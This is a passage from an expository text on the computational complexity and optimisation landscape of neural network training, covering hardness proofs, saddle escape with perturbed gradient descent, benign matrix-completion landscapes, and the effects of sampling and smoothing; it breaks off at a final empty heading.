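The set-cover proof needs an input for every set, so it doesn't show that training is hard when the data has few inputs. Training is easier if the number of inputs and the number of ReLUs in a single hidden layer are both fixed, because an algorithm can go through every way the ReLUs' boundaries could divide the data points and solve an easy problem for each. But Froese and Hertrich (2024), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, prove that if the number of ReLUs can grow, training is NP-hard with only two inputs, even if the task is only to decide whether zero error is possible. Their data force the network's output to form long raised strips across the plane, each made from four ReLUs. Each strip can lie at one of several angles, and its angle encodes a choice in a variant of 3-SAT.

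Allowing weights to be any real numbers can make training harder still. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, prove that training is then equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Such problems are complete for the existential theory of the reals, a class that contains NP and is probably larger. They designed their network's connections to make it difficult to train. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, prove the same result for an ordinary fully connected network with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of ReLUs. For some data sets containing only whole numbers, every global minimum has an irrational weight or bias, so nobody could write out the solution in digits for someone else to check.

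Computers store weights with finitely many digits, which removes this complication. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) show that training ReLU networks is NP-complete when the number of digits in the weights has a polynomial limit, so a proposed solution is again easy to check, but finding one is still NP-hard.

### Data that nobody designed

All these proofs use data constructed to encode a puzzle. They show that no polynomial-time algorithm trains the network optimally on every data set, unless P equals NP. But the proofs don't establish how often hard data sets occur, and real data such as photographs and text isn't constructed from set-cover problems.

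Wang and Pilanci (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, show that the difficulty of training can depend on the data. For networks with one hidden layer and a penalty on large weights, finding a solution within about 0.6% of the lowest loss is NP-hard in general. But the problem splits into two convex problems, one for each label, if any two inputs with the same label are at most 90 degrees apart and any two with different labels are at least 90 degrees apart. A polynomial-time algorithm can then solve it.

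A larger network can also make training easier. *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (Boob, Dey and Lan, 2018) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that fits the data with zero error when the first layer has as many ReLUs as there are data points. In a network with one hidden layer, that many ReLUs are enough because we can project the inputs onto a random line and use each ReLU to bend the output just before the next point, so that the output passes through that point. This constructs a global minimum directly, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would find one.

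An approximate answer may also be enough. Goel and colleagues give an algorithm that, when the number of ReLUs is fixed and the inputs, labels and weights are bounded, gets within any fixed error ε of the lowest loss and runs in polynomial time. But its running time grows exponentially in 1/ε², so it is slow when ε is small.

### After the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness doesn't specify how long the hard cases take, so theorists often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, for some constant c > 0. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted ETH with a faster algorithm, and Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). The exponent in OpenAI's bound is proportional to n log log n/√(log n), which eventually falls below any fixed fraction of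 n. The bound is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open and the NP-hardness results still hold.

The new 3-SAT algorithm doesn't make the subset puzzle easier. Translating subset sum into 3-SAT adds too many variables for the algorithm to help, according to complexity theorist Lance Fortnow's blog post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). The algorithm doesn't speed up 3-SAT in practice either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates that it performs an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses.

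Without the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), several lower bounds on training time lose their support. *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (Froese, Hertrich and Niedermeier, 2021) uses ETH to argue that for a single ReLU with d inputs and n data points, the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to d. Froese and Hertrich used ETH for a similar bound on training four ReLUs to zero error. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026) relies on the single-ReLU bound to call its training algorithm essentially optimal for that case. Without the bound, the algorithm still works but may not be the fastest possible.

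Goel and colleagues give two bounds on the time needed to get within ε of the lowest loss. For two or more ReLUs, they assumed a stronger version of ETH, which is false because ETH is false. For a single ReLU, they assumed that finding dense groups of vertices in a graph takes exponential time, even approximately and even when each vertex has only a few edges. This assumption is also false, because a 3-SAT formula can express the exact problem with a number of variables proportional to the number of vertices, so the new algorithm solves it in less than exponential time.

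All these bounds could still be true, since a false assumption can have true consequences, but they now need new proofs. *On the Hardness of Training Deep Neural Networks Discretely* (Doron-Arad, 2024) studies networks whose weights come from a finite list. It gives a bound on how the running time grows with the network's width, but the proof assumed ETH and no longer works. Its proof that training is hard even with one input, one hidden neuron and one output assumes only that P and NP differ, so it still holds.

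## A saddle point, where a small random kick is enough

Noiseless descent gets stuck at the subset puzzle's minima because the loss rises in every direction around them. It can also stop at a strict saddle, but there the loss falls in at least one direction. A tiny push in that direction restarts training, and random noise can supply the push even when the direction is unknown.

### How a tiny displacement grows

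The loss x² − y² has gradient (2x, −2y), so the origin is a strict saddle with curvature 2 along x and −2 along y. With step size 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.8 and y by 1.2. A run that starts with y exactly zero converges to the saddle along the x-axis. If y starts at 10⁻⁶ instead, it reaches 1 in 76 steps.

The loss barely moves for most of that time. After 60 steps, y is 0.056 and has lowered the loss by only about 0.003. The last 16 steps lower it by more than 1. An engineer who looked at the loss curve after 60 steps could easily think training had finished.

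Changing the sign gives x² + y², which has a minimum at the origin with curvature 2 in every direction. Each step multiplies both coordinates by 0.8, so 76 steps shrink a displacement of 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴. One can therefore tell a strict saddle from a minimum by nudging the weights, continuing to train, and seeing whether the loss drops. This avoids computing the Hessian, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a billion weights.

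### Perturbed gradient descent

Jin and colleagues built this test into an algorithm called perturbed gradient descent:

1. Take ordinary gradient descent steps as long as the gradient is longer than a threshold.
2. When the gradient falls below the threshold, save the current weights and add a random kick, drawn uniformly from a small ball.
3. Take ordinary steps for a fixed waiting period, without any more kicks.
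4. Compare the loss with the loss at the saved weights. If it has dropped by a required amount, carry on from the new weights. If it hasn't, stop and return the saved weights.

The guarantee needs two smoothness conditions. The gradient can change by at most ℓ times the distance moved, as in the classical bound for gradient descent, and the Hessian can change by at most ρ times that distance. For a target accuracy ε, these constants determine the algorithm's settings.

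| Setting | Size, up to constants and logarithms |
|---|---|
| Step size | 1/ℓ |
| Gradient threshold | ε |
| Radius of the kick | ε/ℓ |
| Waiting period | ℓ/√(ρε) steps |
| Required drop in loss | √(ε³/ρ) |

The last two rows follow from a rough calculation. If the curvature in some direction is −γ, the limit on how fast the Hessian can change means this curvature can't disappear within a distance of γ/ρ. Over that distance the loss falls by roughly γ × (γ/ρ)² = γ³/ρ². The algorithm targets curvatures of −√(ρε) or below, and setting γ = √(ρε) gives a drop of √(ε³/ρ). A displacement grows by a factor of about 1 + ηγ per step, where η is the step size, so the wait must be proportional to 1/(ηγ), which is ℓ/√(ρε) when η = 1/ℓ.

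Jin and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a point where the gradient has length at most ε and no direction has curvature below −√(ρε). In other words, it finds an approximate second-order stationary point. The number of steps is at most a constant times

ℓ(f(start) − f\*)/ε² × log⁴(dℓΔ/(ε²δ)),

where d is the number of weights, Δ is any upper bound on f(start) − f\*, and ε is at most ℓ²/ρ. The first factor is the classical bound for reaching a small gradient. The number of weights appears only inside the logarithm. If ℓΔ/(ε²δ) is a million, for example, going from a thousand weights to a billion raises the bound less than eightfold.

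Large gradients and successful kicks both lower the loss by at least about ε²/ℓ per step on average, again up to logarithmic factors. The total decrease can't exceed f(start) − f\*, so the algorithm has to stop eventually.

Jin and colleagues leave one constant in the settings unspecified. *Escaping Saddle Points via Curvature-Calibrated Perturbations* (2025) specifies every constant for a variant that also checks the curvature before it kicks. With ℓ = ρ = Δ = 1 and ε = δ = 0.01, the variant's kick has a radius of 0.0125, and it takes 2,821 steps after each kick for a million weights and 3,374 for a billion.

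These theorems assume a smooth loss with known constants. Nobody knows ℓ or ρ for a large network, and the loss of a ReLU network has kinks, so it satisfies neither smoothness condition.

### Why the kick rarely misses

A kick fails if it lands almost exactly on the ridge that leads back to the saddle. For x² − y², suppose the kick comes from a disc of radius 0.001 and the algorithm requires a drop of 1 after 76 steps. The run stays stuck only if the kick leaves y within about 9.6 × 10⁻⁷ of zero. Those points form a band along the x-axis that covers about 0.12% of the disc. Allowing 13 more steps makes the band more than ten times thinner.

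With more weights, the band becomes a flat region, thin in the direction of escape and wide in all the others. A random kick also has less of its length in any one direction. In a ball of radius 0.001 with a billion weights, the typical displacement along a given direction is about 0.001/√10⁹, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. If the displacement grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, it takes 95 steps to reach 1, while a displacement of the full 0.001 takes 38. The number of weights matters so little because exponential growth makes up for a starting displacement over 30,000 times smaller in only 57 more steps.

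In most landscapes the curvature changes from place to place, which bends the pancake-shaped stuck region into a shape that has no known formula. Jin and colleagues bound its thickness instead. They compare two runs whose starting points differ only along the direction of most negative curvature. The gap between the runs keeps growing, so they can't both stay near the saddle, and the one that leaves does so by losing height. For a kick of radius R, they prove that at least one of the runs achieves the required drop if the initial gap is δR/(2√d) or more. The stuck region therefore covers a length of at most δR/√d on any line in the escape direction. Adding up over all such lines shows that it fills at most a fraction δ of the ball.

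### A bad minimum passes the test

The algorithm stops when a kick does not lead to a sufficient drop in the loss, as happens at a bad minimum. In the two-valley loss, a step of size 0.05 multiplies a small displacement by about 0.63 at the bad minimum, 0.974, and by about 0.57 at the global minimum, −1.024. The displacement shrinks at both minima, so the algorithm returns the saved point as a success. A kick of 0.001 raises the loss at 0.974 by about 4 × 10⁻⁶, but the barrier there is 0.808 high, so escaping would take far stronger noise.

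A small random kick moves the run off the hilltop between the valleys, but half of all kicks push it to the right, where it settles at 0.974 and passes the test.

The guarantee covers only the gradient and the curvature at the returned point. The global minimum's loss f\* appears only in the limit on how long the run can last. The dented bowl from the hidden-basin argument satisfies both smoothness conditions, so the theorem applies to it, but with a hundred weights almost every run misses the dent.

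*Escaping From Saddle Points* (Ge, Huang and colleagues, 2015) analyzes gradient descent with a little noise at every step. One lemma shows that this noise gets a run away from saddles. Another, needed to show that the run settles down, shows that once a run is within about √η of a local minimum, it very probably stays about that close for the next 1/η² steps or so. The second lemma holds for every local minimum, whatever its loss, so the proof that training escapes saddles also shows that a run that gets this close to a bad minimum will very probably stay there for that long.

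The returned point may not be a local minimum. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues (2019) note in *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* that telling saddle points from local minima is NP-hard in general. They avoid this difficulty by considering only strict saddles, which leaves out saddles without negative curvature.

### Noise, random starts and exponential delays

Ge, Huang and colleagues introduced the strict-saddle property that most of this theory uses. Its quantitative form requires every point to have a large gradient, have clearly negative curvature in some direction, or lie close to a local minimum around which the loss is bowl-shaped. On such losses, their noisy gradient descent gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in the number of weights, d. Jin and colleagues put this bound at d⁴ or worse, so going from a thousand weights to a billion would multiply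 it by at least 10²⁴.

A year later, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, showed that even without added noise, plain gradient descent has zero probability of converging to a given strict saddle if it starts at a random point and its step size is below 1/ℓ. For x² − y², this is because only starting points on the x-axis lead to the saddle, and the x-axis has no area.

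In general, the points near a saddle that never leave it lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it, so the surface has zero volume. If the step size is small enough, no two points step to the same place, so gradient descent can be run backwards. Running it backwards from that surface gives every starting point that ends at the saddle. Backward steps can't turn zero volume into positive volume, so the set of these starting points also has zero volume.

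This theorem doesn't bound the number of steps. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018), a survey, notes that convergence with probability one can still be slow. If y starts at 10⁻⁶⁰ in the loss x² − y², it takes 758 steps to reach 1. A random start will almost never be that close to the x-axis, but an earlier saddle can bring a run that close.

Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) used this to build a loss with a chain of saddles, one for each weight, in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points*. At the first saddle, the first weight grows while all the others shrink towards zero. When the first has grown enough, the run arrives at a second saddle, which it can leave only by growing the second weight. But that weight has been shrinking, so the second escape takes longer, which gives the remaining weights more time to shrink.

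Suppose, to simplify, that every weight starts at 0.01, that a weight escapes when it reaches 1, and that the factors are again 1.2 and 0.8. The first four escapes then take 26, 58, 129 and 286 steps. If a fresh kick at each saddle instead gave a displacement of 0.001, every escape would take 38 steps.

If the uphill curvature is 2L and the downhill curvature is −2γ, each saddle multiplies the total time by at least about (L + γ)/γ. The proof uses L = e ≈ 2.718 and γ = 1, so a run with d weights needs more than 3.718^(d−1) steps. That is about 136,000 steps with ten weights and 3 × 10⁵⁶ with a hundred.

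Du and colleagues join the pieces smoothly with polynomials to form a tube, and reflect it in every axis so that a random start in the cube around the origin always falls into one of 2^d copies. Plain gradient descent then takes exponentially long with probability one, while perturbed gradient descent needs polynomially many steps. In simulations with five and ten weights, plain descent's plateaus grew by a constant factor from one saddle to the next, while the perturbed version's stayed about the same length.

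The minima at the ends of the 2^d tubes are mirror images with the same loss. A run stuck on the way to them is therefore still heading for a good solution, even though its loss curve may stay flat for an impractically long time.

The same delay can occur with only two weights. In *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, Zuo (2020) arranged the saddles like a staircase, so that descent has to move right, then up, then right again. With n saddles, the time grows at least as fast as (L/γ)ⁿ. In simulations with nine saddles, plain descent eventually stopped permanently because rounding errors placed it exactly on the centre line of a saddle. So the event that has probability zero in Lee and colleagues' theorem can happen on a real computer. Descent with noise added at every step reached the minimum efficiently.

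Random batches already add noise to training. Ge, Huang and colleagues' analysis covers this noise if it has enough variance in every direction, which it may not. Du and colleagues expect that SGD without enough variance in every direction would also take exponential time in the worst case. Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues therefore add a small random perturbation to SGD too. The perturbed SGD finds an approximate second-order stationary point in about 1/ε⁴ steps, the same rate at which ordinary SGD finds a small gradient. If the gradient of an individual batch can change abruptly as the weights move, their bound on the number of steps is larger by a factor of d.

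### The first plateau of a deep network

Deep networks that start with very small weights often show a long plateau before the loss first drops. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, a paper first posted in May 2026, calculate how long it lasts. In their setting, the first k layers start with weights of size about s, where s is small, and the other layers start at ordinary size. The length of the plateau is proportional to

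- 1/Γ if k = 1,
- log(1/s)/Γ if k = 2,
- 1/(Γs^(k−2)) if k is 3 or more.

Here Γ measures how strongly the inputs and the right answers are correlated. It is the length of the vector you get by multiplying each input vector by its right answer and averaging over the data. Time means the number of steps multiplied by the step size, in the limit of very small steps.

A chain with one weight per layer explains the formula. The output is the product of all the weights, so the slope for one small weight is proportional to the product of the other k − 1 small weights. If the small weights all equal w, then w grows at the rate κΓw^(k−1), where κ is the product of the ordinary-sized weights. With κΓ = 1, the time for w to reach 0.1 is as follows.

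| Small layers | Start at 0.001 | Start at 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 3 | 990 | 9,990 |
| 4 | 500,000 | 50 million |

With one small layer, the loss has a slope from the start. With two, training starts near a strict saddle and its distance from the saddle grows exponentially, as it does for gradient descent on x² − y². With three or more, the slope and the curvature are both zero at the saddle, so perturbed gradient descent could return that point without violating its guarantee.

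Real layers contain many weights and transform their inputs nonlinearly, so Rawal and DeWeese have to show that the chain is still a good model of them. They prove that the small layers stay nearly balanced in size throughout the first escape, and that the signal grows along essentially one direction. The network's total depth and width change only the constant in front. Their proof covers fully connected networks with one output, squared loss and smooth activation functions such as tanh, and requires Γ to be positive. When the target combines several features, their contributions to Γ can partly cancel, which makes the plateau longer.

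The experiments used two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). Once the unknown constant was fixed from a single MNIST setting for each number of small layers, the formula closely predicted the escape times for other starting sizes and for CIFAR-10. The predictions also held under ordinary gradient descent and SGD.

An engineer could use the formula the same way. If a calibrated prediction puts the first drop at step 50,000, a flat loss at step 20,000 is no evidence of a bad minimum. However, the theory only goes as far as the first escape, so it doesn't cover later plateaus or the quality of the final minimum.

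### Problems where every local minimum is global

For some problems, training only has to get past the saddle points. The best-known example is matrix completion, which means filling in the missing entries of a table. Suppose a table lists how similar each film is to every other film, but most entries are missing. If a few hidden traits determine the similarities, we can represent each film by a short list of numbers and predict the similarity of two films by multiplying their lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Training adjusts the numbers so that these predictions match the known similarities. The loss is the total squared error on the known entries, and it isn't convex.

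Ge, Lee and Ma (2016) prove in *Matrix Completion has No Spurious Local Minimum* that every local minimum of this loss is global under certain conditions. The known entries must be a large enough random sample. No film's numbers may be much larger than the other films' numbers, because a table with only a few nonzero entries would look like all zeros in most samples. They also add a penalty to the loss to keep the fitted numbers from growing too large. Noisy descent then finds the correct table from any starting point in polynomial time, with high probability.

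The simplest case has one trait and no missing entries. Let z be the list of true values, scaled to length 1, and let x be the list that training adjusts. The loss is

½ Σ (zᵢzⱼ − xᵢxⱼ)²,

summed over all pairs i and j, and its gradient is 2|x|²x − 2(z·x)z. If this is zero and x is not, x must point along z or directly away from it and have length 1. So the only flat points are z, −z and the origin. The first two have a loss of zero. At the origin the curvature along z is −2, so it is a strict saddle and a small kick gets away from it.

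With a single weight, this loss is ½(x² − 1)², which is half the two-valley loss with the tilt removed, so both valleys are global minima.

When entries are missing, the flat points are harder to list, so Ge and colleagues write the argument as a series of inequalities about sums over all the entries. A large enough random sample approximates each sum well, so the inequalities still hold with small errors.

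A global minimum is also easy to recognise in such a problem. If the gradient is small enough and no curvature is clearly negative, the theorem guarantees that a global minimum is close by. The same local measurements failed on the two-valley loss, but they are enough here because the theorem rules out bad local minima.

In their 2017 paper, Jin and colleagues list other problems in which researchers have shown that all local minima are global:

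- matrix sensing, which recovers a table from weighted sums of its entries
- phase retrieval, which recovers a signal from measurements that have lost their signs or phases
- dictionary learning, which looks for a set of building blocks that can be combined sparingly to give each example
- orthogonal tensor decomposition, which splits a many-dimensional table into simple perpendicular components

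Such problems can have many minima. A tensor with ten components has about 3.7 billion equally good solutions, because one can list the components in any order and flip any of their signs. Saddles lie between these solutions. Ge, Huang and colleagues designed a loss for this problem in which all the saddles are strict.

These results depend heavily on their conditions. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs tables with specially chosen known entries, for which the loss has exponentially many bad minima. It starts from a table with many equally good solutions and changes it slightly. Most of the old solutions become slightly worse than the best ones but remain local minima, much as the tilt 0.2x turned one of two equal valleys into a bad minimum. With 100 rows and one hidden trait, the loss can have at least 2⁹⁸ − 1 bad minima, even when solutions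 that differ only by symmetry count as one.

Requiring all the fitted numbers to be zero or positive can also create bad minima. In matrix sensing, the quality of the measurements is described by a constant that is zero when the measurements preserve the size of every low-rank table exactly. Without the sign requirement, there are no bad minima if this constant is below 1/2. *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (2025) shows that with the requirement, bad minima can appear however close to zero the constant is, and that giving the model more traits to fit doesn't necessarily remove them.

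Extra traits can even make things worse. *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (2026) describes a recovery problem that has no bad minima when the model has exactly as many traits as the true table. With slightly more traits, a bad minimum appears, and local methods started at random points occasionally end up in it.

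## Shallow dents made by a finite sample

Perturbed gradient descent escapes strict saddles, but it gets stuck in any local minimum whose barrier is too high for its small perturbations to cross. Stronger noise can get it out of slightly deeper minima. Such minima often arise because the data set is finite.

The population risk, F, is the average loss over every example the data source could produce. Nobody can compute it for real data, so training lowers the empirical risk, f, the average loss over the examples collected.

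### How sampling makes dents

Suppose a classifier has one weight t. Its input x is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and it outputs 1 if x is above t and 0 otherwise. The right label is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and a right answer has a loss of 0, the population risk is

F(t) = (t − ½)² + ¼,

a smooth bowl with one minimum.

With 1,000 examples, the empirical risk is a staircase, since it changes only when t passes an example. Moving t to the right past an example with label 1 adds an error and raises f by 0.001, while passing one with label 0 lowers f by 0.001. A step is a dent, lower than both its neighbours, when the example to its left has label 0 and the one to its right has label 1. Near x this has probability x(1 − x), which averages 1/6, so the staircase has about 167 dents. Gradient descent can't reach even the nearest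 dent, because the slope is zero on every step.

If f and F differ by at most ν everywhere, then along any path on which F never rises, f can't rise more than 2ν above its starting value. A minimum that exists only because of sampling therefore has a barrier height of at most 2ν. In the example, the two risks typically differ by about 0.014 at t = ½, and this gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples.

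More data makes the dents in the staircase shallower but also more numerous. If the loss on each example is smooth, enough data usually removes the dents, because the slope and curvature of f also approach those of F. If the loss has kinks, dents can survive any amount of data. *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization* (Wang, Díaz and Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with the loss −t² + c|t|, where c is the average of n standard Gaussian random numbers. The population loss is −t², which has a maximum at zero. But c is positive half the time, and f then has a local minimum at zero, whatever n is. The barrier around this minimum has height c²/4, or about 0.000025 for a typical c with 10,000 samples.

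They prove a similar result for robust phase retrieval, which recovers a list of numbers from the squares of random weighted sums of them by minimising the average absolute error. The population risk has no bad minima. But for any fixed number of unknowns from four up, the probability that the empirical risk has at least one bad minimum stays above 0.136 as the number of measurements grows. In their experiments with 100 unknowns, a descent method with added noise still usually found the answer once there were more than about four measurements per unknown.

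### Averaging over nearby weights

Gaussian smoothing replaces the loss at x with its average over random points nearby:

f_σ(x) = average of f(x + z),

where each entry of z is an independent Gaussian random number with standard deviation σ, called the smoothing radius. The gradient of f_σ is the average of z(f(x + z) − f(x))/σ². An algorithm can estimate this from loss values alone, so it works even on a staircase.

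In the threshold example, the population risk has a slope of 0.6 at t = 0.8. With σ = 0.05, the slope of the smoothed empirical risk there is 0.6 give or take 0.075, so it almost certainly has the right sign. With σ = 0.0005, the variation grows to about 0.75, because only one or two examples lie close enough to t = 0.8 to affect the slope, and the sign is often wrong.

Ordinary SGD also smooths the loss somewhat. The noise in one step moves the weights before SGD measures the next gradient, so on average it measures the slope over nearby points. Vardhan and Stich (2022), in *Tackling benign nonconvexity with smoothing and stochastic gradients*, use this idea, due to Kleinberg and colleagues, to relate SGD to gradient descent on a smoothed loss, though the two match only on average.

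### The restricted Cheeger constant

Zhang, Liang and Charikar (2018), in *A Hitting Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, combine smoothing with stronger noise. Each step of their algorithm is

new weights = old weights − η × gradient estimate + √(2η/ξ) × w,

where w is a fresh vector of standard Gaussian numbers and 1/ξ acts as the temperature. With η = 0.0001 and ξ = 1, the step multiplies the gradient by 0.0001 but the noise by 0.014.

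If such a run continues for long enough, the time it spends near each point becomes proportional to e^(−ξf), which is larger where the loss f is lower. Reaching this distribution can take exponentially long when the loss has deep basins. Zhang and colleagues therefore study the hitting time, the number of steps before the run first enters a target set U, such as the approximate local minima. One visit to U is enough because the algorithm returns the best point it has visited.

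Their bound depends on how hard it is to get out of the region outside U. Give each point a weight of e^(−f), and let μ(A) be the total weight of a set A. Let A_ε be A together with everything within a distance ε of it. The restricted Cheeger constant of a region V is

C_f(V) = lowest value, over all sets A inside V, of (μ(A_ε) − μ(A)) / (ε μ(A)), as ε shrinks to 0.

The restricted Cheeger constant is the weight on the boundary of A divided by the weight inside it, for whichever set A is hardest to leave. For a run at temperature 1/ξ, the relevant loss is ξf. When the constant is below 1, Zhang and colleagues prove that the hitting time is at most a polynomial in the problem's other constants, divided by the fourth power of the restricted Cheeger constant.

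In the two-valley loss, let A be the basin of the bad minimum at 0.974. The run can leave A only over the hilltop, where the weight is low. The ratio is about 0.001 for ξ = 10 and about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for ξ = 20, so the bound becomes useless for a deep basin when the noise is weak.

Shallow dents have little effect on the constant, however many there are. Changing the loss by at most ν multiplies or divides each point's weight by at most e^(ξν), so the ratio for any set A falls by a factor of at most e^(2ξν). If ξ is at most 1/ν, that factor is at most about 7.4. The constant for the bumpy empirical risk is then within that factor of the constant for the smooth population risk, which has no dents where training could get stuck.

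The algorithm runs on a smoothed version of f that may differ from F by up to 2ν, which raises the factor to e⁴, or about 55. The bound on the number of steps depends on the fourth power of this factor, so it could grow nearly nine million times larger. But this increase doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the bound remains polynomial.

Zhang and colleagues apply the method to linear classifiers, which choose between two labels according to the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs. The loss counts mistakes, so it is again a staircase. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere. A hidden classifier sets the labels, but some are flipped, with a probability that can reach one half at the classifier's boundary. The algorithm gets within ε of the lowest population risk in polynomial time, given about d⁴/(q₀²ε⁴) examples, where d is the number of weights and q₀ measures how quickly the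 labels become reliable away from the boundary. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and q₀ = 1, that is 100 million examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. An earlier method required a flip probability below about two in a million.

The result is global because the population risk keeps falling as the classifier turns towards the hidden one. Most losses have no such property.

### How shallow is shallow enough?

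Jin, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *On the Local Minima of the Empirical Risk*, show that smoothing can remove dents without such strong noise. Their algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Draw a batch of Gaussian displacements z and measure f at x and at each x + z.
2. Average z(f(x + z) − f(x))/σ² over the batch to estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss.
3. Step against this estimate plus a small random vector, which gets the run off saddles.

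The smoothing radius σ must balance two errors. If σ is too small, the dents remain and can change the curvature by about ν/σ². If σ is too large, the average includes curvature from too far away. A typical displacement has length σ√d, so this error is about ρσ√d, where ρ limits how fast the Hessian of F can change. To find an approximate second-order stationary point with accuracy ε, the algorithm must detect curvatures of about −√(ρε), so neither error can be much larger than √(ρε). This gives σ = √(ε/(ρd)), and the largest tolerable gap is ν = √(ε³/ρ)/d.

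With all constants set to 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 100, the smoothing radius is 0.01 and the thresholds are as follows.

| Gap ν between the two risks | In this example | Loss measurements needed |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about ε^1.5/d | Up to 0.00001 | Polynomially many |
| Between about ε^1.5/d and ε^1.5 | 0.00001 to 0.001 | More than any polynomial in the worst case |
| Above about ε^1.5 | Above 0.001 | No number is enough in the worst case |

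A dent made by sampling has a barrier of at most 2ν, so the polynomial guarantee covers barriers of up to about 0.00002 in this example. This is still a large improvement. According to Jin and colleagues, the best earlier guarantee, from Zhang and colleagues, required a gap below about ε²/d⁸ under comparable assumptions, which is 10⁻²⁰ here.

Jin and colleagues prove that polynomially many measurements can fail just above the lower threshold by hiding a random direction inside a ball. F has approximate local minima only far out along this direction. In a wide band around the ball's equator, f equals a plain bowl that carries no information about the direction. In high dimensions nearly all of the ball lies close to the equator, so nearly every query lands in the band. With 100 weights, only about one point in a million lies outside the band. An exhaustive grid search can still find the direction,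 but it needs exponentially many queries.

When the error exceeds ε^1.5, even unlimited measurements can fail. Escaping a barely detectable saddle lowers the loss by only about √(ε³/ρ), or 0.001 here, so an error that large can hide the way down completely. *Robustness of Quantum Algorithms for Nonconvex Optimization* (Gong, Zhang and Li, 2022) shows that the same thresholds apply to quantum computers, up to logarithmic factors.

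A polynomial number of measurements can still be very large. Gong and colleagues report that the classical algorithm uses about d⁴/ε⁵ measurements, which is 10¹⁸ in this example. Getting the gap small enough can also take a lot of data. For a single ReLU with Gaussian inputs, Jin and colleagues' bound is about d⁴/ε³ examples, or 10¹⁴. These amounts are enough for a worst-case proof, and actual training may need far less.

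### A minimum of the population risk can still be bad

Jin and colleagues' general theorem guarantees an approximate second-order stationary point of the population risk, which is a kind of approximate local minimum. Zhang and colleagues guarantee a population risk at most 5ν above that of the worst such point. Neither guarantee compares the result with the global minimum. If the two-valley loss were a population risk, the point 0.974 would satisfy both guarantees, and collecting more data would only reproduce the loss's barrier more accurately. Zhang and colleagues mention that the population risk has many poor local minima when fitting Gaussian mixtures, which describe data as a blend of bell curves.

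Large networks may not satisfy the assumptions. A network that memorises its training examples can have an empirical risk of zero and a population risk of 0.5. The gap ν is then at least 0.5, far above the thresholds. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis doesn't apply to such over-specified models.

### Smoothing can erase the better basin

Smoothing removes narrow features, good or bad. The dented bowl from the hidden-basin argument has its global minimum in a dent of radius 1/4 and depth 1. With one weight, smoothing with σ = 0.05 keeps 89% of that depth. With a hundred weights, the same smoothing uses displacements with a typical length of 0.5, so almost every sampled point lies outside the dent, and less than 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the depth remains. Descent on the smoothed loss then heads for the bad minimum in the middle of the bowl.

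Jin and colleagues' theorem avoids this problem by limiting how fast the curvature of F can change. If this limit, ρ, is 1, a basin shaped like a Gaussian of width 0.01 can be at most about 7 × 10⁻⁷ deep. A deep, narrow basin would need a much larger ρ, and therefore a smaller smoothing radius.

Too much smoothing can also lead a run to a bad minimum when the good basins are fairly wide. Vardhan and Stich study the loss x² + 10x sin x, which has infinitely many local minima. Its two global minima are near ±4.7, with a loss of about −24.9. Smoothing with radius 3 leaves a single minimum at x = 0, where the original loss has a bad local minimum with a loss of 0. This smoothing still greatly helps a run that starts hundreds of units away, because it lets the run pass many minima with losses in the thousands. In their experiments with radii of 0.5 and 1, the smoothed method escaped poor minima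 that trapped plain gradient descent.

One remedy is to start with a large radius and shrink it gradually. In this example, x = 0 is a local maximum of the smoothed loss when the radius is between about 2.5 and 1.7. A run slightly displaced from 0 then moves outwards and follows a minimum that ends up near 4.7 or −4.7. If the radius drops directly from 3 to 1, the run stays at 0. On the dented bowl with a hundred weights, even gradual shrinking fails, because the run settles in the middle before any trace of the dent appears in the smoothed loss.

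*Probabilistic Smoothing with Ratio-Monotone Transforms for Global Optimization* (2026) describes the guarantees for several smoothing methods as purely local. Newer methods exaggerate the best values before smoothing, and one has a global guarantee with a number of steps proportional to d⁴/ε². The hidden-basin argument still applies, so the constants in such a bound must be enormous for some losses.

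### Noise in practice

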